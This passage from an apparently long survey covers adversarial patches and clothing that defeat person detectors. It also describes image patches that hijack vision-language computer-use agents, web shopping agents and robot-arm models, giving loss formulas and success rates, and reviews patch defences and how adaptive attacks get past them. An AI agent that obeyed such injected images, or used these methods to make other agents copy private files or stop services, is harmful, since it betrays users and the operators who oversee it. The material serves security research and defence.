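He also keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their models on them. This makes sense if the patterns work, but it also prevents anyone else from testing them. Designs can also stop working over time. In 2010 the designer Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair meant to defeat face detection, and he now warns that those looks no longer work. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier worried that products of this kind are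 mostly "security theater" and saw no reason to trust them without serious testing.

### Simon Weckert's shirt

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made much narrower claims for his shirt, Digital Camouflage, than some headlines did. He designed it in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Berlin. According to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human*, he generated patterns with an AI program, tested them on YOLO, and adjusted the design until the detector stopped finding a person.

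Weckert's explanation is that the saturated colours produce strong responses in the network's early layers, while the overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. This is plausible, and the claim about colours resembles the over-activation account of patches, but he doesn't seem to have tested it by measuring the network's internal values.

At least one outsider, Jason Koebler, who reported on the shirt in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (2026), has tried it in front of the detector. According to Upworthy's *Berlin is putting AI cameras on its streets*, the box around him vanished when he held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away. This shows that the effect is real on Weckert's own set-up, but not how often the shirt works when someone wears it, from which angles it works, or whether another brightly patterned shirt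 held in the same place would also remove the box.

Ravenscroft's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* (2026), in the design magazine Dezeen, describes Weckert's project as a shirt that AI video systems cannot detect. Weckert says that it doesn't beat every system, and his project description states that it does not guarantee anonymity and is not a tool for evading the police. Reuter's *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt* (2026) attributes the claim that the shirt evades detection to Weckert and limits it to YOLO.

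Nobody has publicly tested the shirt on the software at Kottbusser Tor, where the cameras began running in early November for a four-week trial. The software looks for behaviour such as fighting, without using face recognition, and alerts police officers, who then watch the footage. A shirt that hid its wearer from the software might prevent an alert, but if anything else in the scene triggered one, the officers would see the wearer as clearly as anyone else in the footage.

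## Patches against vision-language models, computer-use agents and robots

A patch that fools a detector directly causes a missing or false box, but a patch that fools a system that acts on camera or screen images can cause a mouse click, a command or a movement of a robot's arm. Computer-use agents run on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and reply in text. Vision-language-action models control robots from a camera picture and a written instruction.

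### A loss over many tokens

A vision-language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, using the same softmax formula as a classifier. Let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be the tokens the attacker wants, $x'$ the altered picture, and $q$ the text that the model receives with it. The attacker minimises

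$$L(x',y) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(y_j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\,x',\,q)$$

Each term is the ordinary classification loss for one token, given the earlier target tokens. The attacker can then use the masked gradient loop as before.

A long target is hard to produce because one wrong token can spoil the command. If each of 33 tokens has a 90% chance of being correct, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. At 99% per token, that rises to about 72%. In their attack on computer-operating agents, Aichberger and colleagues therefore continued their search until every target token had a probability above 99%.

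However, an agent's software usually extracts a short command from the reply and discards the rest. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) traced which tokens the software keeps and included only those in the sum. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

### Optimised pixels and readable text

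An attacker can also write an instruction in plain words where the model will read it, such as in a pop-up or a product description. This requires no gradients or access to the model, but it works only if the model follows the instruction, and people and software filters can read it too. An optimised patch contains no readable instruction, but computing one normally requires a copy of the model or a closely related model.

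Han and colleagues compared text and image attacks on shopping and booking agents. Text telling the agent to choose the attacker's listing succeeded in 4.8% to 9.6% of attempts, depending on the agent, while optimised pictures succeeded in 85.4% to 96.2%. This doesn't show that image attacks are generally stronger, because the researchers adapted the text from an attack on web forms but computed the pictures with full access to each model. The models were also older open ones, from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen2-VL, and newer models may respond differently to both attacks.

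### What happens to a patch on a screen

A patch shown on a screen avoids the distortion caused by printers, lighting and lenses, because a screenshot copies the displayed pixels exactly. But the attacker can use only whole-number pixel values, and the image may still change before it reaches the model. A website may compress it, a browser may scale or crop it, and most agents resize the screenshot.

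Aichberger and colleagues rounded the pixel values after every step and included an approximation of the resizing in their search. The screen parser, a program that finds buttons and other elements, draws numbered boxes around them on the screenshot, so the researchers chose a region without boxes and checked that their changes didn't make the parser add one.

A patch's position can matter a great deal. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a patch of 700 × 500 pixels on a web page. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position they had used when searching for the patch, but failed in all 96 attempts at eight nearby positions. Scrolling the page could stop such a patch, unless the search included different positions.

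Compression weakens the attack less. When Han and colleagues compressed the pictures on the page as medium-quality JPEGs, their attack's success rate fell from 91.9% to 75.2%. A slight blur lowered it to 82.5%.

### Malicious patches in Windows screenshots

Aichberger and colleagues tested their patches in Windows Agent Arena, an environment for evaluating agents that operate Windows. The agents used Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open models from 2024. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen and appeared either in the desktop background or as a picture in a social media post. The patches were designed to make the agent either run the computer out of memory or open an unwanted website.

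The researchers used 12 user requests and 12 screenshots per setting for the search, and another 12 of each for testing. Each reply counted as one attempt, which succeeded only if it matched the target exactly. The table gives the range over four patches, one for each combination of setting and target. A model can always output its most probable token, or it can sample tokens according to their probabilities.

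| Patch computed for | Tested on | Most probable token | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One request and screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request and screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Many requests and screens | The same requests and screens | 100% | 90–93% |
| Many requests and screens | New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
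| Many requests and screens | New requests, screens and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

A patch computed for a single screen did not work on any other, but varying the screens during the search solved this problem almost completely. However, the new screens were fairly similar to those used in the search. Desktop icons moved without covering the patch, and other posts changed while the attacker's post stayed at the top of the feed.

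The patches also worked when the agent reached them partway through a task. In one test, the agent had to open a browser and find the social media site before it saw the patch. In that test, the two patches succeeded in 67% and 42% of attempts on new screens when the model output its most probable tokens.

Transferring a patch to another model was much harder. Aichberger and colleagues computed one patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision together. On the two versions in their main comparison, it worked in at least 93% of attempts with new requests and screens. It failed on a fourth version, which had the same number of parameters as one of the three and differed from it mainly in its final training.

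### Newer agents and live web pages

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment in September 2026 with five newer open models: Qwen3.5 in two sizes, UI-TARS-1.5, EvoCUA and Aguvis. They computed a separate patch on each model and put it on web pages that the agent visited during a harmless task. The patches were meant to make the agent issue terminal commands that would, for example, copy a private file or stop a service. They tested 600 cases, 120 for each model.

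| Model | Wrote the target text | Software accepted the action | Command had its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

No attack on UI-TARS had any real effect, although it would have looked like the most vulnerable model if judged by the target text alone. Liu and colleagues measured the text on saved screenshots and the other two results on live pages, so part of the drop came from changes in how the browser displayed the patch. The rest came from malformed commands, clicks in the wrong place and agents that returned to their original task.

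Even the 20.3% may overstate how well the attack works, because every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, which is also the first step of the attack. More than half of the successes came from Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model.

Han and colleagues had more success with an easier target. Their attacker alters the thumbnail of a product or profile so that the agent clicks on it, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They tested the attack on a test shop and on 13 public websites, where they replaced one picture in a controlled browser without uploading anything. They counted only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item before the attack. Across 2,250 tasks and four agent set-ups, the agents clicked on the altered item 91.9% of the time. On the public sites, one agent went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9% of all attempts.

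These patches also worked on close relatives of the model they were made for, with success rates of 81% to 94%, but on models from other families the rates were only 4.5% to 23.8%. They may have transferred better between related models than Aichberger and colleagues' patches because a click command is much shorter than the programs those patches were meant to elicit.

The defences that Han and colleagues tried either failed or made the agent much less useful. Three existing defences, designed to catch injected text, inconsistent picture captions or risky actions, lowered the attack's success rate by at most 5.4 percentage points. Strong random noise halved the rate to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of the tasks it had completed before. Giving each item a new random label at every step cut the attack's success rate on retail tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy without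 an attack fell from 100% to 15.9%.

Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checker that compares the proposed action with the user's request and never receives the screenshot, so a patch couldn't influence it directly. They didn't test the idea, and it might not catch the shopping attack, since clicking on a product is what the user asked for.

### Closed models

Aichberger, Liu, Han and their colleagues all attacked models whose weights they could download, so their results don't show whether a patch could take over an agent built on a closed commercial model.

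The closest evidence comes from attacks that appear to change the whole picture. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models (three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash), compared with about 45% for the strongest earlier method. Pictures computed on other models can therefore fool closed models. But the attacker's goal was to make one picture pass for another, which is much looser than making an agent write an exact command.

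*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.4, found that direct transfer was less effective against commercial models than against open ones. The agent patches transferred poorly even between open models, so making a patch that controls a closed agent would probably require a much better method or many queries to the target.

### Patches in a robot's view

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacked OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 that controls a robot arm. At each step, the model outputs seven values: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each value into 256 bins and predicts a bin the way a language model predicts a token.

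An attack that only makes the model choose a wrong bin may achieve little, because the next bin changes the movement by just 1/256 of the range. Wang and colleagues therefore pushed each value towards the end of its range farthest from the correct one:

$$L = \sum_i \Big(\sum_{b=1}^{256} p_{i,b}\,v_b - v_i^{\text{far}}\Big)^2$$

Here $p_{i,b}$ is the probability of bin $b$ for value $i$, $v_b$ is the bin's position on a scale from 0 to 1, and $v_i^{\text{far}}$ is the end of the scale farther from the correct position. If the correct position is 0.3, $v_i^{\text{far}}$ is 1. Another version of the attack turned the arm away from its intended direction.

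The tests used a simulator and four groups of ten tasks, with 50 runs per task. Each patch sat where it didn't hide the objects or the robot. A run failed if the robot didn't finish the task in time.

| Patch | Failures, patch computed on simulated data | Failures, patch computed on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
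| Far end of the range | 99.8–100% | 96.8–100% |

The paper labels the last column "physical", but those tests also took place in the simulator, and only the data used to compute the patches came from real robots. With simulated data, an ordinary loss that only penalised the correct bins did almost as well, making at least 99.5% of runs fail. The choice of loss mattered more with data from real robots. In one group of tasks, the ordinary loss made 61% of runs fail, compared with 99% for the far-end loss.

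Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to rely on the appearance of the few robots in its training data. Four existing defences, including one based on JPEG compression, mostly failed to stop the attack.

They also ran 100 trials with a real robot arm and a fixed webcam, in which the arm had to grasp, place or manipulate objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of the trials. Their main results don't include a failure rate for the same arm without a patch, so it is unclear how many of those failures the patch caused.

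### From one robot model to another

Wang and colleagues' patches worked on versions of OpenVLA trained for other tasks. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to attack models that differed more, computing patches on OpenVLA and testing them on OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with a different training recipe. They optimized the patches to disturb the model's visual features and draw its attention, much as the corner patch did in DETR. In simulation, the share of tasks completed fell from 98.25% to 5.75% on a model trained for all four groups of tasks, and from 97% to 43.5% on models trained for one group each. With patches computed on real recordings, it fell only to 40.25% and 61.5%, respectively.

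Other attacks need less information about the task or the model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed a patch from only the first part of a task and report lower task success rates in simulation and on real robots. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes natural-looking patches that steer a robot towards a chosen action, using either the model's gradients or only its predicted movements. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked the part of the model that processes images, then retrained it to produce similar features for clean and attacked images.

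Companies often build robot models by further training a public vision-language model. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could attack a robot model with access only to the public model it was built from. Their patch covered 5% of the image at a random position. The table shows the share of simulated tasks each robot model completed.

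| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | Patch computed on the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

For OpenVLA and UniVLA, the random patch caused more than half of the total drop in completion rate. It did far more harm than in Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, probably because a patch at a random position sometimes covers the object or the arm. The computed pattern still lowered the rate by another 16 to 22 points.

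π0.5, a newer model, was hardly affected. Pang and colleagues suggest that its training changed the ancestor's internal features too much, and that it smooths out disturbances by refining each movement over many steps. They didn't test these explanations separately. A patch computed on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor, did more damage to π0.5, lowering its completion rate to 82.9%. None of the patches in this comparison was computed on π0.5 itself, so the model may still be vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights.

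## Defences that find, remove or train against patches

An attack confined to one region gives the defender something to look for. If a program can estimate which pixels the attacker changed, it can replace them before the model receives the picture:

$$\hat x = (1-\hat M)\odot x' + \hat M \odot r$$

Here $x'$ is the input picture, $\hat M$ is the program's estimate of the region mask, and $r$ is the replacement, such as black, a blur or a guess at the missing background. This defence would fail against a faint change to the whole picture, because $\hat M$ would have to cover all of it. The program can also miss part of a patch, or erase something important from an unattacked picture.

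### Suppressing sharp changes

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, started from the observation that computed patches are full of abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Their defence, LGS, works like this:

1. **Measure the changes.** At each pixel, compute how sharply the picture changes across and down, and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. Call this map $g$. (It compares neighbouring pixels and has nothing to do with the gradient of the loss.)
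2. **Keep only the busy blocks.** Divide the map into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, and set $g$ to 0 in every block whose average is 0.1 or less.
3. **Suppress.** Multiply each pixel by $1 - \lambda g$, with $\lambda g$ capped at 1.
4. **Classify** the result as usual.

With $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with value 0.8 and $g = 0.3$ becomes 0.8 × 0.31 ≈ 0.25. Any pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black, so the method darkens a patch more than it smooths it.

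On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, patches covering 4% of the picture cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 75.6% to 0.8%. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) raised it to 69.4%. On photographs without a patch, LGS lowered accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points.

Naseer and colleagues compared LGS with an earlier defence called digital watermarking, which covers the areas where the loss gradient is largest. Digital watermarking restored accuracy to 64.6% on photographs with a patch, but lowered it to 52.8% on photographs without one. When there is no patch, the largest gradients tend to fall on the object, so the defence covers parts of it.

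### Putting the defence inside the attack

In these tests, the attacker computed the patch as if there were no defence. An adaptive attacker runs the defence as part of the search. If $T$ is the defence and $f$ the classifier, the masked gradient loop must use the gradient of $L(f(T(x')),y)$.

Some defences contain steps with no useful gradient, such as thresholds. Attackers commonly get around this by running $T$ normally but computing gradients as if it changed nothing. When Naseer and colleagues used this method against LGS, the attack reached its target label for only 18% of pictures, compared with 88% without a defence. They concluded that LGS was by far the most resistant of the methods they tested. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats that conclusion.

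It didn't survive a better attack. For a single pixel, the true slope through the suppression step is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[x(1-\lambda g)\big] = (1-\lambda g) - \lambda x\,\frac{dg}{dx}$$

The trick replaces all of this with 1, so it leaves out the last term, which the attacker could use to make the patch less busy so that LGS suppresses it less. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, computed the slopes through the suppression step directly. The trick was enough against digital watermarking. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each defended classifier still got right, with patches only in the corners.

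| Defence | Attacker's search | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | includes the defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | includes the defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The defences were the same across the rows. The earlier attack on LGS failed because its particular search was weak, and a defence's designers can easily mistake such a failure for evidence that the defence is strong.

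### Other ways to find a patch

Later designers mostly kept the plan of locating and erasing, but looked for signals that an attacker would find harder to avoid.

Jedi, a defence from 2023, looks for high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pixels in the window with value $v$. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0, one split evenly between two values has an entropy of 1, and one in which all 256 grey levels are equally common has an entropy of 8. *SpaNN* (2025) gives the steps for a version that also raises an alarm. The program computes an entropy map, keeps the parts above a threshold based on ordinary pictures, and tidies the result with a small neural network. It fills the marked area with plausible background and runs the classifier on both the original and the repaired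 picture. If the two labels differ, it reports an attack.

Yu and colleagues found that patches produce abnormally large values inside the model, and Zmask uses these values to locate the patch. It compares each value $h$ with its normal range on clean pictures, using a score such as $z = (h-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the normal average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If a feature averages 2 on clean pictures with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6 scores 8. Zmask then traces the high scores back to a region of the picture and covers it.

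Other defences use a second model to find the patch. SAC trains a network to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch, then completes the marked shape so that no strip of the pattern remains. PAD, which needs no examples of patches, looks for areas whose content doesn't fit their surroundings, then uses SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model, to find their exact outlines. Adyolo and NAPGuard treat a patch as another kind of object and draw a box around it.

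A defence can also find patches with a generative model of clean images, which should reproduce ordinary scenes well and patches badly. The defence reconstructs the picture and marks the places where the reconstruction differs most from the original. NutNet does this with a small, fast network. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in many steps, and can use the same model to repair the marked area.

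### Eleven defences on the same patches

Designers had tested these defences on different patches, models and patch positions, so the published figures were not comparable. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on 11 defences, of which nine were practical methods and two came with proofs. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted them on photographs of people and everyday scenes, producing 94,000 images.

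The table shows how well the detectors found people during hiding attacks, measured by average precision (AP). A detection counted as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. Without a defence, AP averaged 30.7. The "worst case" is the lowest AP for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | Signal it uses | Average AP | Worst case | Time per image |
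|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | reconstruction error | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | mismatch with surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | trained patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | sharp pixel changes | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | trained patch detector | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | trained segmentation | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
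| Zmask | internal values | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.2 s |

All nine defences raised the AP on average, and the best three more than doubled it. But none is quite fast enough for a camera that records 30 frames a second, which allows 0.033 seconds per frame. PAD would need about 15 minutes to process one second of video. A defence can also lower the AP. YOLOv7 averaged 65.1 without a defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender.

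LGS ranks fourth, although Chiang and colleagues had broken it five years earlier. The attackers who made these patches knew the detector but ignored the defence, so the table shows how well defences work against an attacker who doesn't expect one.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which got past most of the practical defences. SAC was easy to bypass, PAD held up well, and DIFFender was less affected than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to the complexity of SAM, which keeps attackers from easily obtaining useful gradients, and DIFFender's to randomness, which makes the attacker's search less stable.

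Neither reason is very reassuring. LGS also seemed safe while attackers followed poor gradients, and better estimates of the gradients through SAM could change the result for PAD. The argument for Jedi and Zmask is stronger. According to Zheng and colleagues, a patch needs high entropy and large internal values to work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. But even if attackers can't easily bypass these two defences, both were among the weakest in the ordinary test.

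Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusions about Jedi and LGS in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They computed patches against the detector Faster R-CNN together with each defence. The detector's AP was 37.0 with no defence, 64.4 with Jedi and 24.8 with LGS, so LGS made it worse. SAC did better than in Zheng and colleagues' test, with an AP of 57.7. However, Zhang and colleagues' attack on SAC treated the defence as if it changed nothing, and may have been too weak.

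### Finding the patch and saving the detection

Some researchers had judged defences only by how accurately they located patches. Zheng and colleagues measured this accuracy separately. They divided the number of correctly marked pixels by the total number of pixels that were in the patch, the marked area or both. If a patch has 1,000 pixels and a defence marks 1,200, of which 900 are in the patch, the score is 900/1,300, or 69%.

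This score predicted protection poorly. For one attack, NAPGuard scored 65% and NutNet 21%, yet the AP was 74.4 with NAPGuard and 72.3 with NutNet. Across all the attacks, NAPGuard located patches best, but the attacker's success rate was lowest with NutNet.

A defence can break a patch's pattern by erasing only part of it, and erasing some wall or pavement as well does little damage. Erasing the person does much more, and PAD did this in the physical test, where it often mistook people for patches. It fell behind several defences there that it had beaten on image files.

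For that test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 pictures with a phone, from up to 9 metres away, in five levels of light and at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. Attacks weakened as distance increased, with AP rising from 60 to 85, and they were also weaker in brighter light. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Apart from PAD, methods that did well on image files generally did well here too. The test can't support finer comparisons because it had only 18 pictures per patch, spread across many combinations of conditions.

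A smaller comparison, using one attack, included the two provable defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. With a single patch, undefended YOLOv3 had an AP of 32.2. DetectorGuard raised it to 68.5 and ObjectSeeker to 69.2, while NutNet, NAPGuard and PAD all reached about 87. Adding a second patch lowered AP by less than half a point for the provable defences and by two to six points for the other three.

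This comparison favours the practical methods, because the attacker did not take the defences into account. A proof covers every attack within its stated limits, which include the number and size of the patches, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With these methods, the gap of about 18 points is roughly what a defender gives up for that assurance. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

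### Natural-looking patches

Most of the defences hardly helped against patches designed to look like dogs or other ordinary pictures. The table gives the AP before and after three defences for five attacks. The last two attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, use image generators to make natural-looking patches.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
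| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 58.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

Zheng and colleagues describe the natural-looking patches as evading the defences. That is true of SAC, which marked almost none of their pixels, but these patches also did much less damage than ordinary ones even without a defence. Against each of the six defences in the full comparison, one of the three ordinary attacks produced the lowest AP. An attacker who wanted to hide someone from a defended detector would therefore have done better with an ordinary patch, unless people also had to overlook it.

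Earlier researchers had blamed the defences' failures against natural-looking patches on a lack of fine, sharp detail in those patches. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and typical ones. They argue instead that the trained defences had learned what a typical patch looks like, and natural-looking patches look different.

If so, more varied examples should help. The researchers retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on part of their own collection, which raised AP by an average of 15 points. With NAPGuard, AP during DM-NAP attacks rose from 71.4 to 85.7. The retrained defences also did better against two attacks missing from the training data. On one of these, AP rose from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC, but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with Adyolo.

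Kumar and Agarwal found a similar dependence on the training examples in the simpler task of deciding whether a picture contains a patch. Their best detector was about 99% accurate when it had seen the same patch in training. When they trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best average accuracy was 77% on ImageNet and 80% on a second image collection. They warn that the high figures can create a false sense of security, since nobody can predict the next patch. The detector also only detects patches, so a car or a door lock would still need another way to decide what to do.

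### Training the model on patches

Defenders can also leave the patch in place and teach the model to ignore it. In adversarial training, engineers attack the model while it is learning and train it on the altered pictures with their correct labels. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{M,\delta} L\big(f_\theta((1-M)\odot x + M\odot\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

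The inner part searches for the worst patch for the current model, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it.

Researchers had long trained classifiers on images with faint adversarial changes to the whole picture. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that this training gave poor protection against adversarial glasses and stickers. Under a strong attack confined to eyeglass frames, even the most robust version identified fewer than 40% of faces correctly. That version also lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered faces.

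They replaced the faint changes with a rectangle. To save time, their program searches for the worst rectangle in two steps. It first slides a plain grey rectangle over the picture to find the position that raises the loss most, then runs the masked gradient loop inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version tries only a few positions where the loss gradient is large.

The researchers chose a rectangle because they couldn't know what shape an attacker would use. A model trained on rectangles still classified over 90% of stop signs correctly after a sticker attack, or about 85% with the faster search. The best method based on faint changes or noise reached slightly more than 60%. The sign model classified about 95% of ordinary traffic signs correctly, a few points below the original model. A separate face-recognition model, also trained on rectangles, resisted glasses attacks much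 better than the earlier methods did, although it had never trained on anything shaped like a frame. However, the sticker test used only 40 stop signs, and all the attacks were digital.

Rao and colleagues trained on equal numbers of patched and ordinary pictures, moving the patches during the search. The table shows the error rate under their strongest attack, which optimised the patch's position as well as its pixels.

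| Training | CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | GTSRB (German traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Patches of random noise | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Computed patches, fixed position | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Computed patches, random positions | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Computed patches, optimised positions | 45.1% | 10.6% |

Training on pictures partly covered with noise did very little to protect the model, and training with patches in one corner didn't protect it against patches elsewhere. The improvement did not reduce accuracy on pictures without a patch, where the error rate fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 9.7% to 8.8%, and stayed at 2.7% on the traffic signs.

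Optimising the patch's position may not be the best use of computing time, because it needs extra runs of the model. When Rao and colleagues allowed every method 50 runs per picture, random positions gave an error rate of 35.7% on CIFAR-10, lower than the 45.1% in the table, which took more computing. On traffic signs, a position search that needed less computing still gave a lower error rate than random placement, 10.4% against 20.0%.

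These error rates also depend on how many steps the attacker runs. The CIFAR-10 model trained on random positions had faced 25-step attacks in training. When tested with patches at random positions, it made errors on 16.4% of pictures after 10 steps and 57.2% after 1,000. Adversarial training means that a successful patch takes more computation to find, but a test can only measure the error rate for the attacks that were run.

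### A lighter defence for small devices

Cameras and small robots rarely have the computing power for a diffusion model. *PatchBlock*, by Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), runs on a device's ordinary processor while the graphics chip runs the recognition model. It cuts the picture into overlapping blocks and measures how strongly each block's pixel values are related to those in neighbouring blocks. It then picks out the blocks easiest to separate from the rest and discards 10% to 15% of their information.

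In one test, a toaster-type patch lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.5% to 3.0%, and PatchBlock restored it to 68.7%. PatchBlock took 0.07 seconds per picture on a powerful laptop and 0.32 seconds on a small Nvidia board, compared with 1.13 seconds for Jedi on the same board.

The paper assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but doesn't report an attack designed against it. Given the experience with LGS, the 68.7% figure is best read as the result for an attacker who isn't expecting PatchBlock.

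### Clothes with no small region to find

Locating and erasing a patch works worst when the pattern covers everything a person is wearing, because erasing the clothes also removes most of the person from the image.

Zhang and colleagues tested defences against two kinds of simulated clothing, one made from repeating tiles and one limited to camouflage colours. Under adaptive attacks, an undefended Faster R-CNN had an average precision (AP) of 0.2 against the tiles and 0.3 against the camouflage. None of the seven earlier defences raised either figure above 4.3, although Jedi and SAC had helped considerably against a small patch.

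Their own method, ASD, measures contrast at several scales. It converts the picture to grey and takes blocks of four pixels, with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row. For each block it computes three differences:

$$D^h = \tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v = \tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d = \tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

In a block of one flat colour, all three are 0. If the left column is black (0) and the right column white (1), $D^h$ is 1 and the other two are 0. The program then treats each block as a single pixel and repeats the calculation, which picks up coarser patterns. It blurs the picture wherever the combined contrast exceeds a threshold, rather than erasing those areas, so a person's outline can remain visible. The detector runs on four versions of the picture, one untouched and three blurred using different numbers of scales, and the program merges the boxes. This helps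 against hiding attacks but should make appearing attacks easier, since a false box in any version can remain after merging.

An attacker can respond by using low-contrast patterns, so Zhang and colleagues combined ASD with a detector trained on faint changes. They prove that a faint change always has low contrast on their measure, but wrongly conclude from this that low-contrast patterns must be faint. A plain red square on a white shirt is a large change, but has no contrast except at its edges. The evidence for the combination is therefore experimental, and it is fairly strong. When the researchers restricted a patch to a narrow range of greys to avoid detection, AP fell to 58.8 with ASD alone but stayed at 92.7 with the combination.

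The next table gives AP under adaptive attacks. In every row except the first, the detector had also trained on faint changes.

| Defence | Cardboard patch | T-shirt patch | Tiled clothes | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary detector | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Training only | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Training and Jedi | 72.0 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
| Training and NAPGuard | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
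| Training and LGS | 63.3 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Training and ASD | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

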